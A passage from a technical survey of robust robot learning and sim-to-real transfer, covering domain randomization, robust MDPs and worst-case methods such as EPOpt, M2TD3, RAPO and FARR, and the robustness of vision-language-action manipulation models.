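Training without any variation gave perfect scores in simulation but only 4 successful reaches out of 21 on the real arm. Random parameters raised this to 13, and random forces raised it to 18. The difference between 13 and 18 could be due to chance. In pushing, random forces led to 17 successes and random parameters to 7, a difference that is much harder to explain by chance.

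This is surprising because a fresh random force at each step is a poor substitute for a wrong mass, which causes error in the same direction for a whole episode. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the forces work by taking the simulated robot through a wider range of states, so the real robot is less likely to reach states that were absent from training. That may be enough in slow tasks where the policy corrects the robot's motion ten times a second. Lee and Lee's tests gave a similar result. With altered masses, their trained adversary had no statistically reliable advantage over random pushes.

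Valassakis and colleagues deliberately limited tuning in their comparison, allowing at most two adjustments of the ranges for each task after seeing the trained policies at work. With random parameters, the pushing policy succeeded in only 55% of attempts even in its own simulators, so much of the problem arose before the transfer. The experiment therefore shows that random forces are the better first choice when time is short, but it does not show that they would still do better after weeks of tuning.

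Policies with memory did worse than Peng and colleagues' success would suggest. Memory lowered the real success rate in reaching under every kind of variation, and it never produced a successful slide. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds may be too short to learn much about the dynamics, and that the networks may have needed more tuning. In pushing, the policies with memory had trouble learning the task even in simulation, where they succeeded 33% of the time under each of the three kinds of variation. But poor learning can't explain the reaching results, because those policies were almost perfect in simulation and succeeded only 10% to 29% of the time on the real arm. With memory, they may have learned patterns peculiar to the simulator.

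Two methods that estimate the dynamics explicitly fared no better. One predicts the simulator's parameters from recent readings and commands, and passes the prediction to the policy. Its predictions were off by 11% to 13% of the parameter range, and it never succeeded on the real arm in the two tasks where it was safe enough to test. The other method starts with a second policy that moves the arm for ten steps to probe its dynamics. It reached the target in 97% of simulated attempts and 5% of real ones. Estimating the parameters is difficult partly because different parameters can produce the same motion. A heavy arm with strong motor gains may accelerate just like a light arm with weak ones, and even a policy with memory can't tell them apart if they always behave the same way.

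### How wide the ranges should be

Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much mismatch a policy tolerates when nothing varies in training. Their policy for the simulated HalfCheetah robot scored 11,810 on the standard version. They then changed one property at a time:

| Property changed | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
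|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 11,302 | 10,889 | 4,895 | 1,693 |
| Torso length | 11,474 | 10,544 | 5,924 | 4,802 |
| Thigh length | 11,607 | 9,930 | 8,037 | 4,006 |

An error of 10% reduced the return by 8% to 16%, and an error of 50% reduced it by 32% to 59%. Randomization may not be worth the effort when errors are small, at least for this robot, but a policy trained on a range that is off by 50% is unprepared for real conditions.

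Very wide parameter ranges reduce performance, much as an overly large uncertainty set does. Some combinations of parameters also make the simulator behave too erratically for the policy to learn. Extra variation can also make a policy more cautious. In the sliding task, a policy trained with random forces alone let the object fall off the plate in four of seven attempts and brought it to the target once. When sensor noise and delay were added to training, the object fell only once but never reached the target.

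Engineers usually set the randomization ranges by hand. Valassakis and colleagues started with educated guesses and ran a simple hard-coded controller several times on the real arm and in the randomized simulator. They adjusted the ranges until the simulated paths were about as spread out as the real ones. After training, they tested the policies on the arm and, where necessary, adjusted the ranges and trained again. The policy never learns from real data in this procedure, but the ranges depend on real tests, so "zero-shot transfer" describes only the last stage. Adjusting the parameters one at a time is also difficult because the effect of each depends on the values of all the others.

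An optimizer can take over this search. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, write it as a problem with two levels. If $\phi$ contains the means and variances of the simulator parameters, and $J_\xi$ is the average return under the settings $\xi$, the outer level looks for

$$\max_\phi\; J_{\text{real}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[J_\xi(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

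Evaluating each candidate $\phi$ requires training a new policy and testing it on the target system. Vuong and colleagues used a second simulator in place of a real robot. The optimized distributions raised the average return by 102% on Hopper and 80% on Walker, and by at least 19% in each of five repetitions per robot. But the starting point was weak because it gave every parameter a variance of 1, regardless of its typical size. The gains show that the ranges matter a great deal, but not that the search would find better ranges than an experienced engineer.

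SimOpt, by Chebotar and colleagues, searches for simulator parameters that bring simulated states, rather than scores, close to those recorded on the real system. Vuong and colleagues rightly object that similar motion is only a proxy for the real aim, a policy that performs well. But a program can compare recorded and simulated motion in seconds, while their alternative needs a full training run for each comparison. Tiboni and colleagues (2023) developed DROPO, an offline form of domain randomization. OpenAI trained its cube-solving hand with a method that sets the distribution of simulator parameters automatically.

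### Estimating the dynamics before training

System identification uses measurements to correct the simulator. It is particularly useful when the policy commands motor torques directly, because no lower-level controller corrects small errors. *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots through Real2Sim Dynamics Estimation* (Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a small amount of randomization on a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm.

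They first measured static friction by slowly raising the torque on each joint until it moved. Joint 5 needed 0.44 newton metres in one direction and 0.67 in the other, so a single friction value would have been wrong in at least one direction. They corrected the gravity compensation by hand. For the remaining friction and inertia parameters $p$, a genetic algorithm minimized the difference between simulated and real joint motion,

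$$E(p) = \sum_t \big\|y_{\text{sim}}(t,p) - y_{\text{real}}(t)\big\| .$$

The algorithm simulates the motion with many candidate sets of parameters, keeps the best sets, changes them slightly and repeats. The policy then trained in MuJoCo while 21 friction parameters varied by up to 10% around their fitted values and 42 inertia values by up to 5%. In preliminary tests, wider ranges made training unstable and narrower ones made the policy less general.

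Such narrow ranges worked only with the fit, because randomization around the original values would have missed the fitted ones by a wide margin. The main friction parameter of joint 1 rose from 0.55 to 3.40, and the inertia of six of the seven links changed by more than 5%. The fitted values may still differ from the true ones, because an error in friction can partly compensate for an error in inertia, and a fit that reproduces one recorded motion may be worse for another.

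On the real arm, the gripper moved close to its target and stayed there, with small deviations in some of the four examples shown. Bargellini and colleagues report no success rates or number of trials, so their results can't show how much the randomization added to the fit. The arm also moved without touching anything, and simulators tend to be least accurate when modeling contact.

Another option is to mix real and simulated data during training. Lin and Sun tested this with a method that learns to predict the next state and trains the policy partly on those predictions. They used the standard HalfCheetah as the real robot and an altered version as the simulator. A policy trained with recorded data from the standard robot alone scored 8,376 on that robot. Adding experience from a simulator with 5% too much gravity raised the score to 10,967, but adding experience from one with double the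 gravity lowered it to 5,228.

Lin and Sun also mapped the states of both robots into a shared internal representation, or latent space, to reveal which states play the same part in each. For example, a crouch under high gravity might correspond to a normal posture under standard gravity. With doubled gravity, the method raised the score to 6,060, still well below the result with recorded data alone. The network mostly learned to keep the two sets of data apart instead of finding correspondences. They name two further obstacles: the learned model is accurate only near its training data, and the same reading can lead to different futures in the two environments. They studied a single simulated robot, but the second problem applies to any policy that sees only the current reading, and it is the reason to give a policy memory.

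### When randomization is enough in theory

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) studied how far a policy trained across randomized simulators can fall short of the best policy for the real system. Suppose that training uses $M$ equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, and finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies with memory.

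They compare this policy with one designed by hand that learns from experience which simulator it is in as it acts. Suppose the designed policy loses at most $C$ in any simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses over all $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. Because no loss can be negative, its loss in the simulator that matches reality is at most $MC$.

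How large $C$ is depends on how quickly a policy can learn about its surroundings. Let $D$ be the diameter of the task, a limit on the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Over $H$ steps, the loss of the randomized policy is then at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)} .$$

The loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so the loss per step shrinks as the robot runs longer. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of $H$, because the policy can identify the right simulator and then act almost perfectly.

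These guarantees become useful only after a long time. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $H$, so a bound above $H$ guarantees nothing. For 10 simulators and a diameter of 10 steps, and with the unknown constant in the bound set to 1, the bound falls below $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps, or 46 hours at ten actions per second. Valassakis and colleagues ran episodes of 60 to 80 steps, so their poor results with memory don't contradict the theory.

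The diameter condition requires that the robot can recover from any mistake. Without it, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst rate possible. An arm that drops a part out of reach, or a car that crashes while its policy is still learning about the road surface, violates this condition. The real dynamics must also lie inside the randomized set, but if the simulator simplifies contacts, there may be no friction setting that reproduces them.

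Real parameters vary continuously, so the chance of drawing the true values exactly is zero. The 2021 analysis therefore requires that the policy earn similar returns under similar dynamics, and it replaces $M$ with one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. Wider ranges lower this probability and loosen the bound. Doubling the widths of the uniform ranges for five independent parameters, for example, divides the probability by 32 and multiplies the main term of the bound by 32.

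The policy may do much better than the bound, since many parameters hardly affect the task. But a policy that does well on average may still do badly in the one simulator that matches the real robot, and the factor $M$ reflects this risk. Methods for robust MDPs therefore give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly.

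## Optimizing for the worst plausible dynamics

Robust MDPs score a policy by its worst return over an uncertainty set of possible dynamics. The exact theory assumes that the dynamics can change to the worst case in this set at every step. This assumption is too pessimistic for a robot whose mass stays constant, and practical methods differ mainly in how they handle that pessimism.

### The robust Bellman equation

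For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of probability distributions over the next state that the designer considers possible. The highest achievable worst-case return $V(s)$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

The robust Bellman equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with an added minimum. At every step, an adversary sees the robot's state and action and picks the worst allowed distribution for the next state.

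The equation requires the uncertainty set to be rectangular, meaning the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at any other. Suppose one unknown probability lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0.5 and 0.7. The allowed pairs form a full rectangle if the two probabilities can vary independently, but only a curve inside it if both depend on the same friction coefficient.

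Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because the minimum splits into a separate small problem for each state and action. Repeated sweeps then converge, by the same contraction argument as for false observations. Kim and Sreenath, crediting 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, explain that the problem also has a deterministic policy that is best from every state and needs only the current state. An SA-MDP does not always have such a policy.

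An invented example illustrates the pessimism. An arm lifts a part and then sets it down, and the part weighs either 1 or 3 kilograms. A fast policy loses 20 points with either part, because the arm lags when lifting the heavy one and overshoots when placing the light one. A rectangular set, however, allows the part to weigh 3 kilograms during lifting and 1 kilogram during placing, so the calculated loss is 40. A slow policy that always loses 30 points would then look better, although it is worse with both parts.

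Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, give the example of mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly. Each arm's parameters are unknown but stay fixed through an episode. A rectangular set better models disturbances that change from step to step, such as gusts of wind.

### Reducing the search to one number

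The minimum in the robust Bellman equation ranges over infinitely many distributions. It becomes easy to compute if $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the simulator's own distribution $\hat p$ is at most a budget $\rho$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')} \le \rho .$$

Take any number $\eta > 0$. For a distribution within the budget, $D_{KL} - \rho$ is zero or negative, so

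$$\mathbb{E}_p[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p[V] + \frac{1}{\eta}\big(D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) - \rho\big).$$

To minimize the right-hand side over all distributions, set its derivative with respect to each probability to zero while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. The solution is

$$p_\eta(s') = \frac{\hat p(s')\,e^{-\eta V(s')}}{\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]},$$

which moves probability towards low-value states. Putting it back into the right-hand side gives

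$$g(\eta) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big] - \frac{\rho}{\eta}.$$

Every $\eta$ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the highest of these bounds equals the worst case, so we can search over the single number $\eta$, known as the dual temperature, instead of over distributions. The slope of $g$ is $(\rho - D_{KL}(p_\eta\|\hat p))/\eta^2$, so the maximum lies where the divergence equals the budget $\rho$. Bisection can find this point because the divergence grows with $\eta$.

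Suppose that an action leads to four equally likely next states, worth 10, 10, 10 and 2. Their mean is 8. With a budget of 0.1, three values of $\eta$ give:

| $\eta$ | Probability of the bad state | KL divergence | $g(\eta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 5.68 |
| 0.116 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 6.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 5.49 |

The middle row is the solution. The bad state's probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.46, and the robust value is near 6.3. Reaching the hard minimum of 2 would require the bad state to have probability 1, which takes a budget of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With $m$ equally likely samples, the required budget is $\log m$, so a method that takes the lowest of its samples is usually more pessimistic than its budget allows.

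For small budgets, the robust value is approximately the mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho \operatorname{Var}(V)}$, which gives 6.45 in the example. A KL set with any finite budget has no effect if the nominal model is deterministic, as many robot simulators are. Each action then has only one possible next state, so the variance is zero, and a distribution with finite KL divergence from the nominal model cannot include any other next state. A useful KL set therefore needs a nominal model with some variation, such as a mixture of simulators.

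Budgets also add up over time. A budget of 0.1 per step allows a total divergence of 10 over 100 steps, which is enough to make an event with a nominal probability of 1 in 22,000 certain.

### Learning from the worst episodes

Instead of changing the dynamics at every step, a program can run ordinary randomized episodes and choose which ones the policy learns from. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, maximize the average return over the worst simulators,

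$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi) \,\big|\, J_\xi(\pi) \le y\big],$$

where $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings and $y$ is the return that separates the worst 10%, say, from the rest. This average is known as the conditional value at risk. Using 100% of the simulators gives plain domain randomization, and smaller shares come closer to the worst case. In the 10% version, each round of training has three steps:

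1. The program draws 240 simulators and runs the policy for one episode in each.
2. It picks out the 24 episodes with the lowest returns.
3. TRPO updates the policy on those 24 episodes alone.

For the first 100 of 200 rounds, the policy learns from all the episodes. Using only the worst episodes from the start made training unstable, probably because the policy needs some good episodes to learn to move at all. An episode among the 24 worst does not necessarily come from a hard simulator, since an unlucky start in an easy one may also produce a bad result.

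Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia on Hopper, then tested the policies on a grid of settings:

| Episodes used for updates | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, average settings | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
| All | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 |
| Worst 50% | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 |
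| Worst 20% | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3259 |
| Worst 10% | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 |
| Worst 5% | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 |

Randomization alone nearly doubles the mean. Training on the worst tenth of episodes then lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile, which is worthwhile for most robots. The 5th percentile improves less, and training on the worst 5% of episodes instead hardly raises it further. Training on the worst half brings no clear benefit.

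The policy also tolerated a broad range of torso masses when the mass stayed fixed in training and only the other three settings varied, though the range was narrower than when the mass varied too. EPOpt can correct its distribution of simulators by running the policy on the target system and giving more weight to settings that make the recorded motion likely. In one test, the target was another simulated Hopper whose mass and friction were far from the initial guess. Rajeswaran and colleagues obtained a good policy after 11 episodes on the target, and estimated that TRPO would need more than 20,000 from scratch.

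### A worst case that stays fixed through the episode

Tanabe and colleagues aim at the true minimum over a range of settings but keep the settings constant within each episode. Their algorithm, M2TD3, adds the settings $\xi$ to the inputs of TD3's critic:

$$Q(s,a,\xi) = r_\xi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_\xi}\big[Q(s',\mu(s'),\xi)\big].$$

The same $\xi$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the critic estimates the return of a robot whose mass stays fixed throughout an episode. The policy $\mu$ does not receive $\xi$, because nobody knows the real robot's exact settings. Training updates the policy to raise the critic's estimate while updating a candidate for the worst settings to lower it.

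A single candidate for the worst dynamics can get stuck. If a policy performs poorly with both a very light and a very heavy pole, the candidate may settle on the light pole while the policy gets worse with the heavy one. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates and updates the policy against whichever is currently the worst. It replaces a candidate that comes too close to another or is seldom the worst. On InvertedPendulum with an unknown pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

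The experiments also show how much performance can suffer when a method assumes that the worst case changes at every step. M3DDPG, a method first developed for several interacting agents, makes that assumption. Tanabe and colleagues compared it with a version of their own method that is also based on DDPG but assumes the settings stay fixed. Their version had the higher worst-case return on 17 of 19 MuJoCo tasks. On HalfCheetah with one uncertain parameter, it scored 2240 and M3DDPG scored −130. The settings stayed fixed during the tests, which favoured their method, but a real arm's mass and joint friction are also usually fixed.

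The comparison with domain randomization is closer. Each cell below gives the worst-case return, then the average return, over the same grid of settings.

| Task | M2TD3 | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, two parameters | 4130 / 5440 | 1640 / 6320 |
| HalfCheetah, one parameter | 3140 / 3890 | 3190 / 5930 |
| InvertedPendulum, one parameter | 822 / 966 | 318 / 932 |
| Walker, two parameters | 3140 / 4720 | 2310 / 4540 |
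| "Small" Hopper, one parameter | 2880 / 2960 | 3420 / 3440 |

Across all 19 tasks, M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on 13, and randomization had the higher average return on 13. Randomization did better on both measures in the two tasks labelled "Small", which presumably have narrower ranges. On HalfCheetah with one parameter, M2TD3's average return was a third lower than randomization's, and its worst case was no better. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that worst-case optimization is less stable than averaging. Training for the worst case is therefore most likely to help when the ranges are wide and randomization does clearly worse in part of them, as it did on InvertedPendulum.

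### A soft minimum inside PPO

Robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), by Kim and Sreenath, applies the KL dual to deep reinforcement learning. It keeps the step-by-step worst case but limits it with a budget, and a second budget governs how much weight the harder simulators get. Each round works as follows:

1. The policy runs in the nominal simulator and records a batch of experience.
2. For each recorded state and action, the program computes several possible next states, using simulators drawn from a collection with different physical parameters. The critic estimates the value of each.
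3. A small network predicts the temperature $\eta$, and the program corrects it to fit the budget. The resulting soft minimum replaces the usual next-state value in PPO's targets.
4. PPO updates the policy and the critic.
5. The program scores each simulator $k$ by $h_k$, the average value of the next states that it produces. It then sets the simulator's weight to

$$w_k \propto w_k^0\, e^{-\beta h_k},$$

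where $w_k^0$ is the initial weight. This is called Boltzmann weighting. It is the same exponential shift as before, applied to simulators instead of next states, and the second budget determines $\beta$.

The temperature network is meant to avoid a separate search at every state and action, but the published pseudocode still corrects each prediction by bisection. Small errors in $\eta$ have little effect because the error in the robust value grows with their square. In the four-state example, an $\eta$ that is 20% too high lowers the result by 0.03. The pseudocode in the main text subtracts $\rho/\eta$, as the dual requires, but the detailed version in the appendix omits this term. That omission would have a larger effect, raising the robust value in the example from 6.3 to 7.2.

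Kim and Sreenath claim robustness beyond the simulators in the collection. The KL budget alone cannot provide this, because it allows only next states that at least one simulator produces. Their convergence proof shows that a larger collection approximates the full parameter range it was drawn from, but does not show that it covers effects missing from that range. They also prove that the gap between the nominal and robust values grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the budget. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is below the highest possible return only for budgets under about 0.00005.

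In tests on the simulated Walker2d robot, Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO scored about as well as PPO. Outside it, PPO's return collapsed, randomization delayed the decline, RARL was unstable and EPOpt was cautious. RAPO lost only a modest part of its return. Removing either the temperature network or the Boltzmann weighting made the policy less robust, and removing both led to the steepest decline. The results on Hopper and HalfCheetah were similar, but on Ant the methods were closer together. All methods used the same amount of simulated experience, though RAPO needed more computation per step.

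A harder test used a simulated quadrotor that had to move a payload on a flexible cable along a set path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. The out-of-distribution test doubled both maximums, which made the payload heavier than the 0.28-kilogram quadrotor, and also doubled the ranges of the random forces and torques.

| Method | Crashes outside training range | Error outside it (cm) | Error inside it (cm) |
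|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's error is 36% lower than randomization's outside the training range and almost no worse inside it. The error figures cover only episodes without a crash, which probably makes the other methods look better than they are. The crash rates are weaker evidence. Kim and Sreenath say they counted crashes over 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the count must have worked differently for at least some methods. Zero crashes in 20 episodes is also consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14%. Both tests took place entirely in simulation.

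According to the pseudocode, the recorded episodes all come from the nominal simulator, and the other simulators supply only single steps. The policy may therefore get little practice in the states that a heavier robot would reach after several seconds. This is another reason for caution about real robots, because Valassakis and colleagues suspected that such practice was the main benefit of random forces on their real arm.

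### When the set contains impossible tasks

All these methods depend on an uncertainty set or a range of simulators that somebody has to choose. If a set for a warehouse robot includes shelves that it can't reach, a worst-case method will concentrate on those shelves. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, propose a method called FARR that excludes such cases automatically. It counts a setting $\xi$ as feasible if some policy trained specifically for it can reach a return of at least $\lambda$:

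$$\mathcal{F}^\lambda = \big\{\xi : \max_\pi J_\xi(\pi) \ge \lambda\big\}.$$

The adversary may still choose any setting, but it pays a large penalty for an infeasible one.

In the simplest example, the adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. The robot loses points if it tries to get the bowl and fails. An ordinary worst-case adversary hides the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. If the adversary incurs a penalty of 500 for using the locked cabinet, it chooses the harder of the two open ones, and the robot learns always to try.

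Domain randomization can fail for the same reason. In a grid world, a robot loses 1 point per step while it looks for a hidden goal, and 15 points if it steps into lava, which ends the episode. Most of the possible goal locations are in the lava, so the policy trained with domain randomization learns to go straight into it, as the worst-case policy does. FARR's policy learns to search the safe cells.

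To solve the game, FARR builds populations of robot policies and settings. It repeatedly computes the best mixture for each side, trains a new robot policy against the current mixture of settings, and adds new random settings. Lanier and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, where the adversary controlled the distribution of horizontal pushes on the torso, but not the robot's mass or friction. The ordinary worst-case method failed consistently because the adversary chose impossible pushes. FARR did well at every threshold and randomization at only some. The researchers scored each method by its worst return among feasible settings, which is what FARR optimizes.

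FARR takes a lot of computation because judging whether a new setting is feasible requires training a separate policy for it. To establish the true feasible set for their tests, Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies for each of 121 settings, or 847 policies per robot. A setting can also look infeasible because training failed, most likely in the hard but solvable cases that matter most for training a robust policy. FARR also requires the designer to choose $\lambda$ instead of physical limits, which is easier when they know what performance the task requires but not which conditions the robot will meet.

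### Robustness from a randomized policy

SAC already rewards randomness in the choice of actions. Eysenbach and Levine argued in 2021, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, that this makes a policy robust to certain changes without any adversary or uncertainty set. The argument is easiest to follow for changed rewards in a single decision. Let $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ be the policy's entropy, and let an adversary lower the reward of each action $a$ by $\Delta(a)$, subject to $\log\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)} \le c$. The lowest expected reward it can cause is then

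$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) - c .$$

Maximizing reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximizing the worst case over this set of changes. If two grips are equally good and $c = 1$, a policy that always uses the same grip can lose up to 1 point. A policy that chooses by coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 and loses at most 0.31, because the adversary has to spoil both grips.

The result for changed dynamics is weaker. It gives only a lower bound on the worst case and requires a modified reward that contains the logarithm of the original one, so it does not directly cover a policy trained with SAC on an ordinary reward. The set of changes also depends on the policy and has no simple physical meaning, so an engineer can't use it to check whether the policy would tolerate a 20% heavier payload. The theorem applies to the randomized policy, but engineers often run only its mean action on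 the robot. Even so, the argument makes plain SAC a sensible baseline for robust methods, but the main comparisons for M2TD3 and RAPO omit it.

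## Manipulation policies that act from camera images and instructions

Most policies in the previous sections learned a single task from rewards and took at most a few hundred sensor readings as input. A vision-language-action model (VLA) handles many tasks and works from camera images and a written instruction. According to *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026), a VLA typically combines a pretrained vision-language network with an action head, the part that outputs motor commands, and learns by imitating a large collection of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning comes later, in post-training, when the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures.

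OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, outputs its commands as discrete tokens, one at a time. Its successor OpenVLA-OFT produces commands in parallel, and π0, also from 2024, generates a sequence of commands, called an action chunk, at once. If the arm executes a full chunk before the model processes the next image, an error early in the chunk goes uncorrected until the chunk ends.

Imitation also limits a policy's robustness because demonstrations cover only some situations, as *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) describes. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and a mistake takes the arm into situations no demonstration covers, so every later step is also wrong. Over 200 steps, the policy takes about 19 wrong steps on average. If it could recover immediately, the average would be 0.2. Practice lets the policy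 visit such situations and learn to get out of them.

### Seven changes to a familiar test

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks each, changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT post-trained with reinforcement learning.

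| Factor changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 97.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 58.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 36.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 87.9 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 90.4 |
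| Image noise and blur | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

Across all ten models, performance falls by an average of 62 percentage points with a new viewpoint, 60 with a new starting pose, and 23 with new background textures. Some of these changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera may move to twice its original distance, or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A camera knocked slightly out of place would probably reduce performance less than the table suggests.

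A wrist camera helps because it moves with the gripper and keeps a similar view of the object. When the researchers blacked out only the external camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. The success rate fell to nearly zero when they blacked out both cameras.

In the layout tests, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene hardly affected several models, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the object usually is more than what it looks like.

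They also combined factors in pairs and ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each combination. If two changes each leave 80% of the original success rate on their own, together they would leave 64% if their effects were independent. The actual rates were consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts, so testing one factor at a time overstates how well a model will perform when several things change together.

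Training on more varied demonstrations recovered some of the lost performance. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations under varied conditions and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Overall success on the full benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training and test conditions came from the same generator, so the camera result shows only that a model can learn to handle a kind of variation included in its training.

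### How much the instruction matters

Rewording the instruction lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 16 points, but tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy makes little use of the instruction. When they left the instruction blank, the policy did about as well as before on the suite of object tasks, and its success rate fell significantly only on the suite of long tasks. When they replaced the target, for example asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the policy had been trained to pick up the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm often went for the original object.

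The likely reason is that the scene alone identifies the task in much of the benchmark, so a model can score well without reading the instructions. Their claim that models tend to completely ignore instructions is too strong, because blank instructions reduced performance on long tasks and rewording lowered OpenVLA's score by 50 points.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, measured the effect of conflict between image and instruction. They trained a small VLA on short movements, such as lowering an object, then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. The arm moved in the instructed direction in 98 of 100 cases with the matching image and in 63 with no image, though the drop may partly reflect an unfamiliar input. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, it did so in 35 cases, below the 50 expected by chance, so the image could override the instruction. Robustness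 to rewording is therefore of little value as a safety property. A model may perform well on reworded instructions because it makes little use of them, in which case a correction from the operator may not help either.

### Adding robustness to post-training

Post-training usually optimizes success under nominal conditions. RIPT-VLA does so without a critic. The model attempts the same task $K$ times from the same start, each attempt $k$ earns a reward $r_k$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and its advantage is the difference from the average of the others:

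$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k} r_j .$$

If six of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 0.29 and each failure gets −0.86. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 97%, all eight attempts succeed in 78% of groups, so a model that has nearly mastered the nominal tasks has few failures to learn from.

Two papers from late 2025 propose methods called RobustVLA, and only the November one uses reinforcement learning. It is by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, a different team from the one behind SA-PPO. They start from OpenVLA-OFT with RIPT-VLA's adaptations and add two penalties to the PPO loss:

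$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\|\nabla_s \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\|_2^2,\; G_{\max}\big)\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\mu_\theta(s)-\mu_{\theta^-}(s)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The first penalty, with weight $\alpha = 0.005$, discourages the probability of an action from changing steeply with the observation, and $G_{\max}$ caps the penalty. It resembles the SA-PPO penalty but uses only the slope at the recorded observation, whereas SA-PPO searches the whole error budget for the worst reading. Computing the slope for every pixel would take too much memory, so the method computes it with respect to the language network's internal representation. The penalty therefore does not directly limit the image encoder's sensitivity.

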